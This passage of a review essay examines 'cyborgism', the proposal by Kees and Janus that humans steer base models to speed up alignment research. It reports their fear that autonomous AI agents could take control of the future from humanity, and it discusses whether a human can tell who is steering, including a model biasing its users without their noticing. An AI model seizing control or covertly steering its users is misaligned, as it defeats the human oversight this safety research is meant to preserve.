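By this standard, models tuned on preferences were more diverse than base models. Their working programs varied less, but many more of their programs worked. As an invented example, suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 100 programs. If 20 of the base model's programs work and 18 of those are distinct, it scores 0.18. If 80 of the tuned model's programs work and 40 of those are distinct, it scores 0.40. Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 story prompts, though in that test another language model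 judged both quality and similarity.

This is the best evidence against the guide's preference for base models. Someone who can read only 20 completions may get more usable ideas from a tuned model. A well-written opening page could narrow the gap by making more of the base model's completions good. The measure gives every usable output the same weight, but a researcher may be looking for one idea that a tuned model would almost never produce.

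### When many attempts are allowed

Rare good answers are easier to test for in mathematics, because a program can check each attempt. Researchers measure how often a model gets at least one correct answer in $k$ tries, which they call pass@$k$. The tuned models in these experiments were trained by reinforcement learning on problems rather than on people's ratings of chat answers.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised success on the first try from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems. Success within 256 tries fell as training continued, and with enough tries the base model overtook the trained one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after this kind of training. The base version solved all 29 within 64 tries,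 but its success rate on a single try was only about 24%. On this evidence, a short period of training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. Longer training in the same experiment also produced what the paper considers modest but real gains in reasoning.

In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), by contrast, reinforcement-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 kept a wide lead over the base versions at every number of tries up to 16. This result may be compatible with those of the other experiments, since the base models in those had up to 64 or 256 tries.

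The results for small numbers of tries matter more for Loom, because users read only a few completions at most forks. With that few, the trained models are ahead. Hundreds of tries are practical when a program can check them, but no program can pick out the best reply to Christiano. These experiments also used small models, so we can learn little from them about the much longer training used for the leading models of 2026.

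### Drafting with one model and refining with another

The camp team couldn't test the guide's two-stage workflow fairly because their models were mismatched. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) tested it more fairly, using the base and tuned versions of the same Llama 3.1 model. The base version wrote new maths problems with solutions from three examples. The tuned version then corrected each one while keeping its basic idea.

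Zhu and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the results and tested it on 500 school maths problems. It got 17.8% right after training on problems from the tuned version alone, about 22.5% with problems from the base version alone, and 29.8% with the combination. The combination also helped when GPT-4o, a stronger model, did the refining. The small model scored 22.4% after training on problems written entirely by GPT-4o, and 35.8% after training on problems drafted by the base model and refined by GPT-4o.

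This is good evidence that a base model's drafts can contain something useful that a tuned model's drafts lack. But the task was to produce a varied set of exercises, where variety is valuable in itself, while a researcher usually wants a few good ideas. Prompting can also make a tuned model's output more varied. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o to write as a different person each time, its maths problems became about as varied as the base model's by their measure, although much of the variety was in incidental details.

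Wang and colleagues combined a base model and a tuned model within a single answer. In their best version, the base model generally supplies the next word where its predictions are uncertain, and the tuned model supplies the rest, including punctuation and formatting. Four expert judges found the mixture more creative than the tuned model alone for 79.6% of prompts in one set and 61.8% in another, and also rated its quality higher. Mixing two tuned models gave little benefit, so the improvement seems to have come from the base model.

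The base model contributed most near the start of each answer. This fits the guide's advice to generate more completions near the start of a tree, although here a fixed rule, rather than a person, made the choices.

Developers can also train for variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a tuning method that yielded a model whose output had 35.1% more unique words than that of Meta's tuned Llama 3.1, with higher quality. However, more varied wording doesn't always mean more varied ideas. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which tuned models used more varied words than their base models but expressed less varied meanings. Even so, the sameness of tuned models in 2023 came partly from how developers trained them, and other training can reduce it.

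### Which base models people can still use

*The Compleat Cybornaut* predicted that companies might release fewer leading base models, while open ones would remain plentiful. The first prediction was already coming true in spring 2023, when OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002. Commenters on the Conjecture reply thought LLaMA, which had leaked from Meta, was the strongest base model the public could still get.

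The second part has held up too. Researchers have since been able to work with base versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo, whose weights anyone can download. But the experiments described above, including the one published in September 2026, all used base models from 2024 or earlier, so their results may not carry over to newer models.

A recent base model can also pick up a chatbot's habits without annealing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean example of a base model, but warns that the developers of newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, may have trained them on text from other language models. They could have done so unintentionally, because chatbot text has become common online since 2022. The slight preference for 7 in Llama 3.1's base version doesn't settle whether it was trained on such text, since people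 favour 7 as well.

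## Could cyborgism help solve alignment while humans stay in charge?

Kees and Janus published *Cyborgism* in February 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI's plan for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI meant to hand more and more of this research to AI assistants while humans mostly supervised. Kees and Janus thought that building such assistants would speed up the arrival of autonomous agents, which they expected to eventually take control of the future from humanity unless people coordinated to prevent it. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before that happened, without making it happen sooner.

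### The argument

The first premise is that base models are not agents. An agent chooses actions to pursue goals with little human help, while a base model, in the simulator picture, only continues a text. Kees and Janus list four things it lacks: a result it aims for, coherence over long documents, consistent output, and information about its present situation beyond what the prompt reveals, without which it can't reliably give the date.

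All four are defects in a research assistant, so anyone who wants a reliable one will try to repair them. The second premise is that these repairs supply the missing parts of an agent. This is easy to see for a genie, since following orders takes nearly every skill an agent needs, but less obvious for an oracle, which only answers questions. A document that opens with a question can continue in many ways besides a correct answer, so the developer has to make the model try to answer. A good oracle also has to split hard questions into parts, keep track of the parts and know the current state of the world.

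Kees and Janus conclude that a strong oracle would look much like an agent in a box with a narrow channel to the outside. Their argument is about skills, and it shows that research on oracles would help people build agents, which is enough for the post's case. But a system could have all of these skills without any lasting ambitions, so an oracle wouldn't necessarily have goals of its own.

Another argument is that assistants would be of little use until developers had made most of the repairs, and by then a dangerous agent would be close. The period in which such assistants are both very helpful and fairly safe would therefore be short.

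The third premise is that a human can supply the missing parts instead. The researcher has the goals, remembers the project and discards the errors. The model's defects can then be useful. It has no preferences that make it hard to redirect, and it can look at a problem without the habits of someone who has worked on it for months. It will reason from an impossible assumption. Erratic output matters less when the researcher needs only the best of many attempts.

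Kees and Janus infer that researchers who work this way could speed up alignment research with less danger. That follows only if the method works and helps alignment more than it helps AI development in general. The post lists both conditions as possible points of failure and describes the evidence for the method as mostly anecdotal.

It also warns that making a tool more useful tends to make it more like an agent. A missile's designer can improve its shape and sights but can't predict the wind, so past a certain point the only way to make the missile more accurate is to install a computer that steers it in flight. Loom has the same problem, because a record of which branches a researcher kept is good data for training a model to choose branches itself. The post warns against automating human choices like this, but Janus's appendix to it recommends training custom models on users' interactions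 and feedback.

### What the guide adds

*The Compleat Cybornaut* acknowledges that cyborgism may have a high "alignment tax", meaning the performance people give up by choosing a safer system. Without good tools and workflows, a human with a base model might get much less done than an AI agent working alone.

In 2023, "The Compleat Cybornaut" suggested that models could roughly manage write-ups and literature reviews, but not sound theories, theorems or new experiments. It suggested there was more room for the method in AI governance, where relevant material is spread across fields such as economics, sociology and international relations. It also described a possible interface that would check a researcher's instructions for anything likely to produce agent-like behaviour, and ask for confirmation before sending them on. The interface might have to consider several users' requests together,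 since individually harmless tasks could be dangerous in combination.

Another use is behavioural evaluation, which means testing how a model acts in carefully designed situations instead of examining its internals. Someone who has steered a model for hundreds of hours may notice behaviour that a standard test would miss, as Janus did with mode collapse. This seems the safest of the guide's suggestions because it doesn't require the model to contribute good ideas about alignment. It also applies to tuned models.

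Since leading base models might become scarce, the guide calls cyborgism a "practice" or "attitude" whose habits could outlast them. Those habits may well carry over to tuned models, but the safety argument depends on the first premise, which a tuned model may not satisfy.

### Can anyone tell who is steering?

In the comments on *Cyborgism*, David Scott Krueger said the most fundamental objection is that we don't know how to say whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. One person replied that the question was critical, but asked whether the problem was any worse for cyborgs than for other systems with a human in the loop. *Cyborgism* concedes that its idea of agency is informal and that, for now, the safeguard is the researchers' good judgement.

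Janus's own account shows why the question is hard. While exploring the story that gave Loom its name, Janus felt able to steer the text anywhere without writing a word. But Janus had selected only for a revelation about something that resembled the problem at hand, and did not choose or foresee the story's premises, or even that the answer would take the form of an operating manual. A choice among eight completions supplies at most three bits of information, so the model determines nearly everything else in the paragraph.

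This doesn't refute Kees and Janus's claim that the human is in charge. In their account, an agent's preferences nudge its thinking at many points towards the same end, and in a cyborg only the human's preferences do this. The claim can be true even if a base model writes almost every word, as long as the model doesn't push consistently towards anything.

A consistent bias can mislead the user even if no goal is behind it. If all eight completions share an assumption, the user can't select against it and may never notice it. One commenter expected a failure of control to look more like the emergence of new goals that neither person nor machine had at the start than like a struggle between them. They thought this more manageable in many ways than aligning an autonomous AI, partly because it would develop gradually.

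Researchers could test the claim by giving the same opening page to several people with different aims. Finished texts that followed those aims would support the claim. If the texts kept reaching the same conclusions instead, the model would be steering them more than its users realised.

### How much faster could research go?

Another commenter objected that the human would hold everything up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the slow steps limit how much a process can gain when the other steps get faster. If a model speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor of $k$, the whole job gets faster by

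$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

If a model makes 40% of a researcher's work ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.56 times as fast. Even if that 40% took no time at all, the project would go only about 1.67 times as fast. To work ten times as fast overall, the researcher would have to hand over at least 90% of the job to the model.

The commenter would have been very surprised by a gain of even 50%. By the formula, this roughly means expecting models to take over less than a third of the work. Someone who replied agreed that full agents would eventually overtake human-led teams, but argued that nobody yet knew how far human steering could go, so people should build the tools to extend it.

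*Cyborgism* has a better answer, which is that Kees and Janus mainly wanted researchers to do kinds of thinking they couldn't do before, rather than speed up existing work. Amdahl's law describes the time needed for a fixed job, so it can't measure the value of an idea that a researcher would otherwise never have had. But the case then depends on such ideas appearing, and Janus had found GPT-3 of little direct help with alignment.

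The human's slowness also has one safety advantage. A cyborg whose goals had gone wrong would still work at roughly a human pace, which would limit the damage and give others time to notice.

### Who else would use the tools?

Kees and Janus worried most about dual use, since anything that helps alignment researchers think may also help the people building more powerful AI. They were hopeful mainly because they saw alignment research as verbal and philosophical, with little experimentation, and AI capabilities research as mostly quick trial and error. A tool for exploring ideas in prose should therefore help alignment more.

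This is hard to reconcile with the guide, which classes technical alignment research as variance-hostile. The two views are compatible if the tools help mainly with the early, conceptual stage of alignment work. Even then the advantage may be small because, according to the post, capabilities researchers might also benefit a lot from thinking better.

The proposed remedy was to restrict access. At first, the developers would avoid public demonstrations and tools that work well straight away for anyone. If that wasn't enough, they would keep the code private and choose who could use it, and they would abandon a project if the risk became too great. Kees and Janus recognised that the mild measures would probably work worst for the most effective tools, because other people would want those most. But strict secrecy also keeps the tools from alignment researchers who don't know the right people.

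In practice, access was only partly open. A reader who found the public version of Loom frustrating was told that newer versions were private and that anyone interested should send a message. Three months later, the guide explained the method publicly.

### The risk to the user

A commenter called Flipnash used a similar method, tracking the branches with the version-control program git, but gave it up. Flipnash described no longer sensing a barrier between the generated text and their own thoughts, much as a player stops noticing a video game controller. In that state, cruel remarks from a character hurt, and the model will continue a despairing line of thought as readily as any other. Flipnash also warned about losing sleep.

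Janus had experienced the same thing and had deliberately designed interfaces to encourage it, believing that a good interface should be invisible. But Janus found that seeing many completions at once weakened the emotional effect, because it showed how arbitrary each one was. For example, a cruel remark means less when it appears beside seven other things the character might have said. Janus was still affected by text that felt true, and thought only psychologically resilient people should take up the practice.

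The reply makes sense for a single fork. Over a long session, though, the user keeps the completions that seem most meaningful and continues from those, so the text may become increasingly likely to move that person. Both sides of this exchange rely on personal experience, so it doesn't show how common the harm is. It does suggest that the close integration the post hoped for could make it harder for users to judge whether they were still in control.

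### What came after

In July 2024, Kees and Sofia Vanhanen released a tool from the cyborgism project, described in *Pantheon Interface*, that reverses the usual arrangement and has the AI prompt the human. The user types a stream of short thoughts, and AI characters called daemons respond with questions and comments. A typical daemon lists many possible responses, then narrows them down to one. The user can ignore all the daemons and keep writing.

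Pantheon was designed to make the model adapt to the user, instead of requiring the user to adapt to the model as Loom does. As a result, base models do much less in Pantheon than Kees and Vanhanen had intended. They wrote prompts that gave base-model characters useful personalities, but the characters produced nonsense when given a user's notes, which looked nothing like the prompt. The daemons therefore ran on a chat model, by default GPT-4o, and the base model only suggested what the user might write next. The chat model brought back mode collapse, so the developers had the daemons favour surprising comments to stop them from repeating themselves. One early user thought that this discarded many of the best questions.

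Pantheon's developers made it open source because they expected the possible harms to be fairly minimal. Under the original post's reasoning, a tool that greatly sped up research would have been harder to release so freely, so the decision suggests they had modest expectations for Pantheon. The post also described hypothetical software to help several people think together, and Kees later worked on group discussion.

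Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) shares cyborgism's aim of amplifying people instead of replacing them, but drops the rule that the model should have no goals. Branwen proposes continually training a model on one person's writing, corrections and preferences until it imitates that person's values. The model would ask its user whenever it was unsure. The user would decide what was worth doing, like the board of a company, and leave the methods to many agents.

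Branwen also relies on Amdahl's law and wants to become 100 times more productive. Under that law, the human can do no more than 1% of the work, and Branwen expects the design to allow more than 99% autonomy. Branwen accepts that the proposal can't solve alignment in general, but hopes that frequent questions will keep the model's values close enough to the user's for one lifetime. In Kees and Janus's view, this would give up the main safeguard, because a model with a slightly wrong copy of someone's preferences is still an agent with preferences of its own.

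Cyborgism has become a minor topic in the field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts about 800 links into research agendas but has no heading for cyborgism, which appears only as a cross-reference under work on shaping the characters that models play. The rival strategy has a group of headings called "Make AI solve it". There is also a heading for "Scientist AI", a plan for powerful models that speed up science without being agents, so some researchers still share the hope behind the first premise.

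The review is weak evidence that people have stopped using the method, because it covers papers and posts but not chat servers such as Discord, where the cyborgism community gathered. LessWrong's page for the *Cyborgism* tag is still a stub, but people have kept adding new posts under the tag.

### When models do research alone

The guide said that some of the limits it saw in 2023 might be temporary, and the one on theorems no longer holds. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and the next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Later that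 month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

Models have also become capable at AI research work. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set with checkable answers. The report also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

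These results don't refute the first premise for base models, but that premise matters less now that the most capable systems are agents. The results fit the second premise well, since developers tried to make models reliable and keep them on task, and the models became agents along the way. The argument about timing is harder to judge because, although agents have become very useful, we can't yet say how close they are to the kind that Kees and Janus feared.

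The results most weaken the practical case for having a human supply the missing parts. People can still do so, but the alignment tax has risen steeply. In 2023 the choice was between a cyborg and an unreliable assistant. Now a team that steers every paragraph is competing with systems that can finish a day's work, or prove a theorem, from one instruction. Researchers who keep steering for safety's sake may fall behind those who don't.

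The human role is more secure where nobody can check the answer mechanically. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone has to decide whether those assumptions describe a real AI system and whether the theorem would make that system safer. Much of alignment research consists of such questions. METR reported in November that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so humans may not keep this advantage.

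"The Compleat Cybornaut" suggests that if models could do alignment research on their own, cyborgism would become a way to limit what they do and to keep for humans any critical steps that depend on human insight. Humans would have a much smaller role than in the original plan, and they would need to recognise which steps are critical before handing over the rest.
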